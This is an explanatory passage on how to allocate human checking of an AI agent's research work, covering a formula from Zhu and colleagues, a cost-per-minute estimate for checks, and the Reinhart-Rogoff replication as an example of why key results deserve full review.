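The main reply to the objection that oversight takes too much effort is that people don't need to check everything. Zhu and colleagues asked a person to make only three decisions per study, and that person approved the question and the method before seeing the final estimates. This order matters because someone who has seen an attractive result may be tempted to accept the method that produced it.

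Zhu and colleagues also have a formula for how to divide a person's attention. For each stage of the work, *λ* is the share that should go to a decision at that stage instead of general supervision of the project:

*λ* = ln(*χnA* / *Z*) / *A*

Here *n* is the number of alternative outputs the model generates, *χ* is higher when those outputs are closer in quality, *A* is how effective attention is at that stage, and *Z* is how effective general supervision is. With *χ* = 2 and *A* = *Z* = 3, the best share is 77% for five alternatives and 46% for two. If *χnA* is no greater than *Z*, the best share is zero, and the agent can do the stage without a separate human decision.

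The formula is a useful argument that some stages don't need a human decision, but a team can't use it to decide how to spend its time. The experiment didn't measure any of the four quantities, and the formula follows from the assumption that more alternatives make the work harder to coordinate. It also leaves out how much harm an error would do, which is the main reason to ask a person before deleting files.

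A rougher calculation that includes the harm values a check at *pdL*/*t* per minute, where *p* is the probability that a stage contains an error, *d* is the probability that a person would catch it, *L* is what the error would cost, and *t* is the length of the check in minutes. Suppose there's a 10% chance that an agent has misunderstood which customers to include, a person would notice 80% of the time, and the mistake would cost $5,000. A ten-minute check is then worth $40 a minute. Half an hour spent looking for a $100 formatting mistake that has a 5% chance of existing, and that the person would find half the time, is worth about 8 cents a minute. The inputs are guesses, but the difference is large enough that the first check would still be worth more if the guesses were poor.

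Some results deserve a full check because so much depends on them. Kubota and colleagues give the example of a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked government debt above 90% of GDP to much slower growth. The paper became central to debates about public spending cuts. A later replication, begun by a graduate student, found a spreadsheet error, omitted data and an unusual way of weighting countries. Correcting these problems greatly weakened the result. Reinhart and Rogoff were experienced economists working without an agent, so human work can need an outside check too.

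A person who checks only a few points can miss errors that occur between them. In the medical study, a person could have approved the question, the method and the conclusion without noticing that 184 eyes were missing. Reading all the code might have revealed the loss, but a program can instead count the eyes at each stage and show the person the counts before they approve the results. The person then has to decide whether the missing eyes belonged in the study.
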